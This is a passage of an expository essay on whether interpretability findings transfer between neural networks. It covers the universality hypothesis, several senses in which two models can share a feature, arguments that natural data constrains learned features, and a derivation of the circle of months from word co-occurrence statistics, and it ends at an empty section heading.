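# Do interpretability findings transfer between models? The claim that natural data constrains the features networks learn

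## What a feature is, and what it means for two models to share one

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. The work is slow, and researchers usually study one network at a time. But people often care about a different network, such as next year's version, a larger model, or a commercial model whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. If a researcher finds that one language model stores the months of the year in a circle, we want to know how much that tells us about other models.

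In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) set out to test claims that the AI company Anthropic had made about its model Claude 3.0 Sonnet. They had no access to that model's internals, so they tested Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, and assumed that similar features form in both. Many interpretability researchers make the same assumption, partly because different models learn from similar natural data. Whether it is reasonable depends on what a feature is and what it means for two models to share one.

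### Basic terms

A neural network consists of layers of *neurons*, simple units that each output one number. When a language model processes the word "August", each layer represents the word as a list of numbers called a *hidden state*, which has thousands of entries in a mid-sized model. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, for example that a word names a month. Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the more strongly the property is present.

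The word "feature" has no settled definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reserves it for units that do not break down into simpler independent factors. Some of these units need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B all arrange the twelve months in a circle. A circle takes two dimensions, but its two coordinates are not separate features, because a month's horizontal position narrows down its vertical one.

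*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons. A neuron that responds to "August" might also respond to car parts and legal terms, which does little harm as long as the three rarely appear together. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network trained to separate these features. It learns to write each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a *latent* and is a candidate feature. One latent might be active on "August" and little else.

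A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as which month a sentence mentions, from hidden states. A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to hidden states to change the model's behaviour, for instance to turn an answer about March into one about April. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation, such as working out which month falls six months after August. The *seed* is the random starting point of a training run. Two seeds give two networks with different weights, even if the training is otherwise identical.

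### The universality hypothesis

Research on whether separate networks learn the same things predates today's language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traces it to Li and colleagues, who found that many neurons in a network correlate highly with neurons in retrained versions of it. The best-known statement of the idea is in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020), an essay mostly about the image classifier InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they labelled speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The third claim is the universality hypothesis.

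Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors form in four image networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and also neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that two neurons with correlated activity may not represent the same feature, since a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would be active on many of the same pictures. Ideally, they wrote, researchers would characterise several features, find them in many models, and show that the same weights connect them in each.

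They also wrote that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) goes further, claiming that without universality, efforts to understand large language models would be practically doomed. That seems too strong. A team can analyze one widely used model even if its findings don't transfer to others, though it would have to start again with each new model.

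Later writers distinguish a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis, but they define them differently. For Ronge and colleagues (2026), strong universality means that all models necessarily converge on the same fundamental units, and weak universality means that models converge on similar features given a similar task, dataset and architecture. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, use "strong" for the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training. Their weak form claims only that models share common principles, which each model implements in a somewhat arbitrary way. Ronge and colleagues' weak form is therefore close to Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's strong form, and two networks that differed only in seed and learned different features would count against both. From here on, "strong" and "weak" are in Ronge and colleagues'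 sense.

### Five senses of sharing

Neither form defines when two features are the same. The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* argues that most disagreements in this area are about which kind of sameness counts, rather than about the facts. That is a fair diagnosis, and the kind of sameness also matters in practice. Moving a steering vector between models requires some map between their hidden states, whereas reusing a circuit diagram requires both models to do the computation the same way.

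Most of the literature uses one of five senses of sharing, ordered here roughly from weakest to strongest. These do not include giving the same answers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stress in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that similar outputs can come from different internal representations, and that seemingly similar representations can yield different outputs. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) derived both mismatches mathematically for simple linear networks.

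#### Sense 1: shared information

Two models share a feature in the weakest sense if an observer could read the same fact out of both. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives an exact version for whole representations. Write X for the input and Z₁ and Z₂ for the two models' representations of it. They are similar when

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0,

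which means that once an observer has either representation, the other adds nothing about the input. In practice researchers usually settle for less. They train a probe on each model and check whether both probes recover, say, the month.

A model can contain information that it doesn't use, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Engels and colleagues gave three models 144 prompts of the form "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 right and Mistral 7B got 125. GPT-2 got only 10, about what guessing among twelve months would give, even though it also has the circle of months. The philosophical paper *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats information and use as separate criteria for calling something a representation.

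#### Sense 2: shared similarities

A stricter test is whether both models place the same inputs close together. Suppose model A arranges the months in a circle, so August is next to July and far from February. Model B gives each month its own direction at right angles to the other eleven, so every pair of months is equally far apart. A probe could read the month perfectly from either model, even though they differ in which months are close together.

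Similarity scores measure agreement of this kind. CKA compares all the pairwise relations between inputs, while mKNN compares only each input's nearest neighbours. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) links such scores to reading out information by showing that CKA in effect measures how well the best linear readouts from two models agree, averaged over many possible tasks. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 claim that increasingly capable models converge on one shared statistical model of reality, is about agreement on which inputs are similar. The course notes *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) contrast it with the search for "Rosetta neurons", individual neurons that respond alike in different models.

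#### Sense 3: a match after a linear map or rotation

Two networks need not use the same coordinates, so comparing their hidden states number by number is pointless. Researchers instead look for a single transformation that maps one model's hidden states onto the other's. Klabunde and colleagues arrange the candidate transformations in a hierarchy. The most restrictive kind only reorders the neurons. Rotations and reflections are less restrictive but still preserve every distance. Invertible linear maps can also stretch and compress the space, and affine maps add a shift.

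The choice of map matters for the months. If model C squashes the circle into a very thin ellipse, a linear map can restore it but no rotation can. If the ellipse is thin enough, April ends up beside October, so A and C match under a linear map even though different months are neighbours in each. This is why the ordering of the senses is only rough. If every distance were exactly the same in two models, some rotation would always map one onto the other, perhaps with a reflection and a shift.

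Researchers disagree about whether to permit stretching. Some argue for it on the grounds that the next linear layer can undo any invertible linear map, so the network need not behave any differently. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues against it because training is sensitive to such maps, and because any score that ignores them gives the same result for every representation with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. With only twelve months in a space of thousands of dimensions, some linear map will take any twelve points onto any other twelve, unless the points are specially placed. A linear match between the months is therefore informative only if the researcher fits the map on other words and then checks where the months land.

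#### Sense 4: matching neurons or latents

Even when a rotation lines up two whole spaces, a neuron in one model may have no counterpart in the other, partly because of superposition. Suppose model A has a neuron for August alone, and the closest neuron in model B mixes August equally with two unrelated features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that two such neurons correlate at only 1/√3, about 0.58, even if the models contain exactly the same features.

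Longon and colleagues then showed the effect in small networks that differed only in seed and had to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Among the features that both networks in a pair represented, almost no neuron had a counterpart that mixed them in a similar way, and the best correlations were nearly all below 0.5. When they matched SAE latents instead of neurons, agreement rose sharply in the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell in those with 8, perhaps because the two smallest networks had few features in common.

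When a feature is a circle, two latents would be enough to span it, but both would have to be active together, which the SAE's training penalises. Engels and colleagues argue that the dictionary is therefore likely to learn many latents for one circle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) illustrates this by colouring each point on the ring of months by the latent that contributes most there. One dictionary might have a latent for each month and another a latent for each season, so two models could represent the same circle without their latents matching one to one. Even retraining an SAE on a single model can change the latents it finds.

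Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, deliberately made networks' units match less closely while preserving the networks' shared similarities. They trained image networks on handwritten digits, some with an extra training term that pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, and CKA was 0.976 for both kinds of network. A score for how alike the networks' neurons are in their overall response patterns fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks also sent different digits along more separate pathways and did slightly worse on heavily blurred images, so the lower score reflected a real difference in how they processed images.

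#### Sense 5: shared computation

In the most demanding sense, two models share a feature only if the same computation produces it and the same later steps use it. Representations of the months show that models can share a feature in the less demanding senses without sharing it in this one. Small networks trained only on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock) add using circular representations. We might therefore expect a language model that represents the months in a circle to answer "what month is six months after August?" by moving halfway round it.

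*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B has the circle at the word "August" but answers the question by ordinary addition. By layer 18, at the end of the question, the model has added 6 and 8 to get 14, largely with 28 neurons that it also uses for ordinary sums. Later layers turn 14 into February. To test this, the researchers copied the relevant part of the hidden state from "6+8=" into an unrelated months question, and the model tended to answer February. When they copied in the other direction, from months questions into plain sums, the model output the predicted total in over 60% of cases (counting answers like 114 in place of 14) and never output a month.

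This narrows the interpretation of Engels and colleagues, who took the circle to be the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. They had shown that moving a day or month to a new place on the circle changes the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Both results can be true if the circle supplies the month as an input and the addition happens elsewhere. A second model could have an identical circle, down to the individual latents, and still compute the answer by rotation. Feucht and colleagues do not assume that their mechanism exists in any model other than the one they studied.

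Testing for shared computation is hard because researchers seldom have a full description of the algorithm in even one of the models. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that doesn't need one. They count two algorithmic descriptions as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To estimate this, they generate many variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task, then check whether the two sets of variants can be told apart from their hidden states alone. They tried the test on networks built to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Some networks sorted the list and others counted, and all were at least 96% accurate. On an equivalence scale from 0 to 1, the different sorting methods scored an average of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting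 methods. If the test proves reliable on large models, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a large one that tests as equivalent.

Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that "the same circuit" might mean components at a similar depth in both models or components with similar connections to one another. Trott adds that when the models differ in size, it is unclear whether to compare absolute or relative depth.

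## The argument that natural data pushes models toward the same features

Two networks that start from different random weights have no obvious reason to end up sharing features in any of these five senses. Researchers expect them to because both networks learn from photographs or text that come from the same world. Spelled out, this *data-constraint argument* has five steps:

1. Natural data has structure that does not depend on any model. Photographs contain edges, and sentences about July resemble sentences about August.
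2. A network predicts the data better if it represents this structure, so training rewards it for doing so.
3. Only a few representations allow good predictions.
4. Training finds one of those few despite differences in seed and architecture.
5. Interpretability tools recover features that the network really has, and not artefacts of the tools.

The steps in this argument come from neuroscience, philosophy and machine learning, and some have much better support than others. Few people dispute that natural data has structure or that representing it is useful. Most of the disagreement is about how many different representations would work and whether training produces the same one each time.

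### Edges from natural images

In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) point out that natural images contain regularities that random images lack. Many of the important ones involve more than two pixels at a time, as when an edge runs through many pixels.

In a better-known paper from June 1996, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, they tested what a simple learner would make of such images. They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. An algorithm then described each patch I as a weighted sum of 192 patterns φᵢ, adjusting the patterns and the weights aᵢ to minimise

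E = Σ [I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. The second penalizes spreading activity over many patterns instead of a few. An SAE applies much the same idea to a network's hidden states.

The patterns started out random, but after about 400,000 patches, nearly all of them had become short edges or stripes, each with its own position, orientation and scale. Many cells in V1, the first visual area of the mammalian cortex, respond to such patterns. Three different formulas for the penalty S gave similar results.

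The edges could still have been an artefact of the method, so Olshausen and Field also tested it on artificial images built from scattered pixels, gratings or edge-like patches. Each time, the algorithm recovered the components they had used, so the edges it found in photographs reflected structure in the photographs. Finding that structure still required a suitable method. When principal components analysis, an older method that captures only pairwise correlations, was applied to the natural images, its patterns spread across the whole patch and mostly looked nothing like what V1 cells respond to.

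This is good evidence for the first two steps, at least for edges, but much weaker evidence for features such as "dog" or "sarcasm". Olshausen and Field left open whether the same approach could explain the later stages of vision.

### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) is the clearest source for the third step. Its *contravariance principle* is that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more those solutions resemble one another. For example, there are many ways to tell a black picture from a white one, but probably far fewer to recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

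Cao and Yamins picture a landscape in which each point is one setting of a network's parameters and height is performance. If the landscape has a single peak, every successful network must be similar. If it has many peaks far apart, which one a network reaches depends mostly on accidents of its history. They think object recognition is closer to the single peak. Networks that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories can predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual areas, after a linear mapping, even though they weren't trained on brain recordings. The networks' early layers also predict V1 better than Olshausen and Field's sparse code does. This fits the principle, since recognising objects is a harder goal than reproducing a patch efficiently.

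The principle was informal, however, and without an independent measure of difficulty, researchers could call a task hard just because its solutions agree. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) supplies a measure. It counts a neuron as "used" if the task's inputs carry it across the threshold where it switches on and the next layer responds to its output. A task's difficulty m for a given layer is the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of a given design can get its error below a chosen level.

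Suppose that a linear map, plus a shift, matches two networks exactly at two adjacent layers. Yamins and Nayebi prove that in the earlier layer, which has d neurons in the first network,

share of neurons with an exact counterpart ≥ m/d.

The proof relies on the threshold at which a neuron switches on. Crossing it puts a kink in the next layer's response that no linear map can remove. The kinks in the two networks must therefore coincide, so the neurons that cause them must match too. On a hard enough task, networks that match in Sense 3 (after a linear map) also match in Sense 4 (neuron by neuron).

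Another theorem shows that if networks match at the final layer, their earlier layers match too, provided the networks have no redundant units. It can fail for a vanishingly small set of parameter settings. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training would lead to those settings, but they haven't ruled it out. They also haven't measured m/d in real networks. They guess that it is often moderate or high, because language models keep improving as they grow and so presumably use the extra capacity.

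The result is also narrower for transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. The theory predicts that individual units match inside the attention and MLP parts of each layer, but it predicts only a linear match in the residual stream, the running total that those parts add to. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, where this theory gives no reason to expect matching coordinates.

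### Many tasks, large models and simple solutions

Contravariance is about networks that solve the same task. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the bolder claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that even networks that learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge because both kinds are projections of one underlying world. Yamins and Nayebi expect much weaker agreement between such networks than between networks that solve the same task.

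Huh and colleagues propose three pressures toward convergence, one of which is the number of tasks. Every training example and task constrains the representation, so fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few. Predicting the next word of internet text amounts to many tasks at once.

Another pressure is model capacity. If a best representation exists, two small networks may be unable to express it and learn different approximations, whereas two large networks can both learn it. But larger networks can also fit the same data in more ways, so their representations could differ more. Huh and colleagues therefore add a third pressure, a bias toward simple solutions, which they think grows stronger with network size.

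The capacity argument assumes there is one best representation, which is close to what the third step is supposed to establish. The bias toward simplicity comes from the network and its training rather than from the data, so two architectures could both favour simple solutions but differ in which solutions are simple for them. Of the three pressures, only the number of tasks is clearly about the data.

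*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) also attributes convergence mainly to tasks varied enough to cover the structure underlying the data. Huh and colleagues suggest that a special-purpose system short of energy or computing power might take shortcuts and diverge from other systems. *Disentangling Representations* suggests instead that such limits could help networks converge by stripping out irrelevant activity.

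It is also unclear what the networks would converge on. Huh and colleagues propose a statistical model of which events in the world occur together, but their derivation holds strictly only if each observation preserves all the information about the event behind it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the measurements behind the hypothesis.

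### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth reached a similar view by thinking first about the world and then about networks. Under Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, a small summary of one part of the world usually contains all the information about it that matters far away, and a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same summaries. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence* gives the example of a gear. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but we need only its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the machine will do. Wentworth adds that most human concepts are summaries of this kind. If so, people would also recognise the features that networks share, which does not follow from the five steps alone.

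Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this under stated conditions. A "latent" in their paper is an unobserved variable in someone's model of the world, and has nothing to do with the entries in an SAE's dictionary. Two learners, Alice and Bob, each model the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, which might be the detailed states of two separate chunks of a gas. Alice explains them with a variable A, and Bob with a variable B. The conditions are:

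- *Agreement on observables.* Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation.* X₁ and X₂ are independent given A in Alice's model, and independent given B in Bob's.
- *Redundancy.* Alice could work out A from either observation alone, so A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature meets these conditions, at least approximately. We can estimate it from either chunk, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give no further information about the other. When the conditions hold, B determines A, whatever variable Bob has chosen, because both chunks contain the information about temperature and B accounts for all the information the chunks share.

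The guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob could choose either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since both satisfy mediation, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if A can be recovered from each of them. The theorem tolerates small errors, so the bias of a die counts as a natural latent if the first 500 rolls and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate.

The theorem proves less than the hypothesis claims. Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem does not show that everyday concepts generally qualify. It also guarantees only that B contains the information in A, which is the weakest of the five senses of sharing. Bob's version of temperature might lie along one direction, or it might be scattered through his model in a form that no linear probe could read. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents, since these are the smallest variables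 that explain how the observations are connected, but they offer this as an intuition.

### Agreement may come from shared training

Most language models are transformers trained on overlapping collections of web text, so they might learn similar features for reasons that have little to do with the world. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that strong models trained on the same data may simply be better at picking up its quirks. Similar features are better evidence of the world's influence when the models were trained on different datasets, and better still when one is a language model and the other a vision model.

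Phillip Isola, senior author on the Platonic paper, told the magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". Alexei Efros, who advised three of the paper's four authors, thinks they are wrong. He noted that the test used images and captions chosen to contain very similar information, whereas much of what we meet in the world is hard to translate between images and words. Huh and colleagues concede that developers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware, either of which could make models more alike.

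Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even strong agreement between models would not show that the models represent reality. An internal state that is active for dogs also correlates with the light that dogs reflect, and perhaps with horses in poor lighting, so correlation alone can't establish which of these the state represents. They consider the evidence compatible with the more modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

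The modest claim is often enough for interpretability. Someone who carries a finding from one transformer to another, both trained on web text, needs the two to share the feature, whether it comes from the world or from the habits of people who write online. The feature's origin matters when the second model has different data or a different architecture, which are the cases where weak and strong universality differ.

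### More than one abstraction may do

Wentworth and Lorell begin from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, which is that two theories can make the same predictions but have completely different internal structures. Human concepts seem to vary in this way. A reader of Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that abstractions differ across languages, cultures and academic fields, even though human brains are nearly identical in design. Concepts also depend on sensors. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, so only the first could be expected to form a concept of blue.

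Wentworth replies that abstractions of course depend on data. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they would immediately recognise it as a thing if we took them somewhere snowy. He argues that with enough data, differences in starting assumptions should stop mattering. This is a good reply about what learners could come to share, but it is less helpful for comparing two trained networks, because a researcher has to work with the features the networks have now, not those they would learn from more data.

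*Implications and Evidence* discusses a distinction, due to John Maxwell, that makes the disagreement more tractable. All learners might reach the same abstraction, or different learners might choose from a limited set of useful ones. In the second case, a feature found in one model has a fair chance of appearing in another, but researchers still have to check.

### Shared features that people do not recognise

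An *adversarial example* is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Researchers long treated these errors as bugs in particular networks, which made it puzzling that the same altered image often fooled networks with other architectures and training sets. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced the errors to *non-robust features*, which are patterns in the data that predict an image's label well but are brittle and make no sense to people. A later critique, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), describes these features as noise-like, in contrast to robust features such as distinct edges and meaningful combinations of colour.

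*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) highlights two findings from Ilyas and colleagues. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new images well. Removing non-robust features from the training data made networks harder to fool but also less accurate. If different networks learn the same non-robust features, that would help explain why one altered image can fool several of them.

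This supports the first four steps, since the data seems to have led different networks to the same patterns, but it undermines the hope that we will have names for the shared features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), though, found that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones and argues that they may be more interpretable than they appear. Other non-robust features are artefacts of the dataset with no such connection.

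### Rare and abstract concepts

Data constrains some concepts much more than others. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write in English. They suggest that two models can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information.

Rare concepts raise a similar problem even when both models learn from text. If a concept appears in only a handful of documents, representing it badly barely raises a network's average prediction error, so many different representations work about equally well. *Implications and Evidence* makes a comparable point about people. We have almost no direct experience of quantum mechanics, and for a long time teachers explained it with an awkward mixture of waves and particles.

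Some of the concepts that matter most for AI safety are abstract. In a comment on the same essay, Wentworth gave a probability of at least 85% that the things humans care about are natural abstractions. He was less certain about human values, partly because they differ widely between cultures. The argument is therefore more persuasive for features such as edges and months than for concepts such as fairness.

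### What would follow for interpretability

If all five steps held, researchers could build a catalogue of features once and check each new model against it, much as Olah and colleagues hoped. They could also study a small open model in place of a closed one, as Ronge and colleagues assumed. The catalogue would still not explain how each model computes with its features, as Llama's circle of months showed.

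If networks could fit natural data well with many different sets of features, or if training reached a different set each time, researchers would have to study every model from scratch, and a study of an open model would be weak evidence about a closed one.

A failure of the fifth step alone would be harder to notice. If SAEs divided up shared features differently, the catalogues would disagree even though a linear map could carry a probe or steering vector from one model to the other. SAEs could also produce similar features from models that had learned different ones. Olshausen and Field obtained edges directly from pixels, without a trained network, so edge-like latents in two image models may tell us more about the pictures than about what either model learned. Running the same tool on an untrained network is a useful check. Yamins and Nayebi note that networks with random weights often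 predict brain activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones.

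## Theory: how the statistics of text can fix the shape of a representation

We can test the data-constraint argument most directly where someone has derived a representation's shape from the data alone. The clearest case so far is the circle of months that Engels and colleagues found in language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from how often the names of the months appear near one another in text. Its proofs are about *word embeddings*, which are much simpler than language models. A model such as word2vec gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in.

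### From word counts to embeddings

Word2vec learns only from pairs of words that appear close together, so a table of pair counts contains everything it can learn. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i in the text, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs up to sixteen words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. If words appeared independently of one another, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The matrix M* measures the departure from this:

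M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry always lies between −2 and 2. It is zero when two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they appear together three times as often as that.

The link from this table to a trained model comes from Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They showed that training a slightly simplified word2vec amounts to minimising

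‖WWᵀ − M*‖²,

where each row of W is one word's embedding. In other words, training tries to make the dot product of any two embeddings equal the two words' entry in M*. An exact match is usually impossible, because the vocabulary has thousands of words and each embedding only a few hundred numbers. The best approximation uses the *eigenvectors* of M* with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern that assigns a number to every word in the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue says how much of M* the pattern accounts for. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the strongest patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth, the nearest words no longer formed a recognisable topic.

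In this simple model, the best solutions are all rotations or reflections of one another. Training from very small random values reaches them by learning one eigenvector after another, starting with the one that has the largest eigenvalue. Two seeds should therefore give embeddings that match in Sense 3, after a rotation or reflection. The derivation for random starts drops some terms that become small, and Karkada, Simon and colleagues leave a fully rigorous proof to later work.

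The simplifications seem fairly harmless. They replace word2vec's training objective with a polynomial approximation and use a particular weighting of word pairs. The resulting embeddings scored 65.1% on a standard set of analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?), compared with 68.0% for word2vec.

Another simplification matters more for comparing models. Word2vec normally learns two lists of numbers for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. If a linear map stretches one set of lists, a compensating map on the other set can cancel the effect, so the data alone would allow a squashed circle. Karkada and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the two sets start out as rotated copies of each other. The exact shape therefore depends on how training begins as well as on the text.

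### Why the months form a circle

The part of M* that covers the twelve months is itself a table. January appears near February and December more often than near August. If the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, January and March have the same entry as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this property *translation symmetry*, because moving every month forward by the same amount leaves the table unchanged. Each row is then the row above it, shifted by one place.

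Number the months from 0 to 11 and write C(r) for the entry of two months that are r months apart. Now multiply the table by a wave that completes n cycles in a year, cos(2πnj/12). The result for month i is

Σⱼ C(j − i) cos(2πnj/12) = [Σᵣ C(r) cos(2πnr/12)] cos(2πni/12).

The bracket is the same for every month, so multiplying the wave by the table gives the same wave times a constant, which means the wave is an eigenvector of the table. A sine wave with the same number of cycles is also an eigenvector, with the same constant. Plotting each month's cosine value against its sine value puts the months at equal steps round a circle. They go round once in calendar order when n = 1, and twice when n = 2, which puts January and July in the same place.

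The sizes of these loops depend on how quickly the association between months fades as the interval grows. On Wikipedia the decline is close to exponential. Let the year have length 2, and let σ be the interval over which the association falls by a factor of about 2.7. The squared amplitude of the nth loop is then

aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

If σ is 0.5 (a quarter of the year, or three months), for example, the first loop has a squared amplitude of 1/(1 + σ²π²), or about 0.29. The second and third loops have squared amplitudes of about 0.09 and 0.04. A plot of the two strongest directions therefore shows a circle. A third direction adds a wave that rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle shape, like a Pringle. Researchers had already noticed this shape in language models.

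The formula is a limit for a very large number of evenly spaced words, so it is only approximate for the twelve months. The exact version for twelve words gives 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, which means the first loop accounts for about 56% of the variation among the months.

Symmetry determines which loops are possible, but their relative sizes depend on how often each pair of months appears together. The calendar circle is the largest because months that are close in the year appear together most. If each month appeared mainly with the one half a year away, a different loop would be the largest.

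Historical years have a similar symmetry but don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. The theory also explains why a linear probe can read the year from a representation. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and the bound on the squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components the probe uses.

### Tests on Wikipedia and in a language model

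Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings made from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The months formed the predicted circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted open curve. The researchers left out "May" when choosing the plot's axes because it is also a common verb. They computed the embeddings directly from M* rather than by training, so the comparison shows that Wikipedia has approximately the assumed symmetry. The claim that training would find the same embeddings depends on the 2025 paper.

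The embeddings do not match the theory exactly. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars. An unusually large number of Wikipedia articles discuss the wars, so those years are not interchangeable with their neighbours in the text, and the embeddings reflect this. The theory also predicts the loops' absolute size poorly, because its simplest form assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, while the real matrix has about as many negative ones as positive. It is better at predicting the loops' relative sizes and the number of cycles in each.

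The months also formed a circle in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, in the hidden state at the end of the prompt "The month of the year is [month]". When the prompt was only the month's name, "May" was out of place in every layer. With the longer prompt, it moved towards its proper place on the circle from layer to layer. A word embedding cannot make this correction because it has a single list of numbers for both the month and the verb "may".

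This is good evidence that word-pair statistics shape hidden states in at least one language model, but weaker evidence that they are the only cause. Karkada and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models learned these statistics before more complicated patterns, which would give word pairs an early influence on the representation. They have no theorem about later training.

### The circle without the months' own counts

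If the circle came only from how often months appear beside one another, removing those counts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every entry in M* for a pair of months to zero, the value for words that appear together only as often as chance predicts. Their abstract instead describes the change as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur.

The months still formed a circle, in the right order, in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The dot products between the months' embeddings even came close to the deleted entries.

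The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Word i has a season tᵢ in which it is most common, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

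P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K measures the overlap between the two words' seasons. The chance of seeing two words together now depends only on how far apart their seasons are. Translation symmetry therefore follows from the model and no longer needs a separate assumption.

The model also explains why the circle is robust. The seasonal pattern in M* gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, and only 144 entries pair one of the twelve months with another. With enough other seasonal words, setting those entries to zero hardly changes the strongest eigenvectors. It also helps that the embedding has fewer dimensions than there are words, because an embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the zeros too.

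Karkada and colleagues checked this by building embeddings for only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the months' own entries still at zero. The months came out in the right order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, the order was lost.

This is a concrete example of something closely related to Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents. The time of year explains the association between seasonal words, and many different words carry information about it. Two models could therefore learn the same circle from texts with few sentences in common, if both texts mention enough seasonal things.

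### Chords and stars

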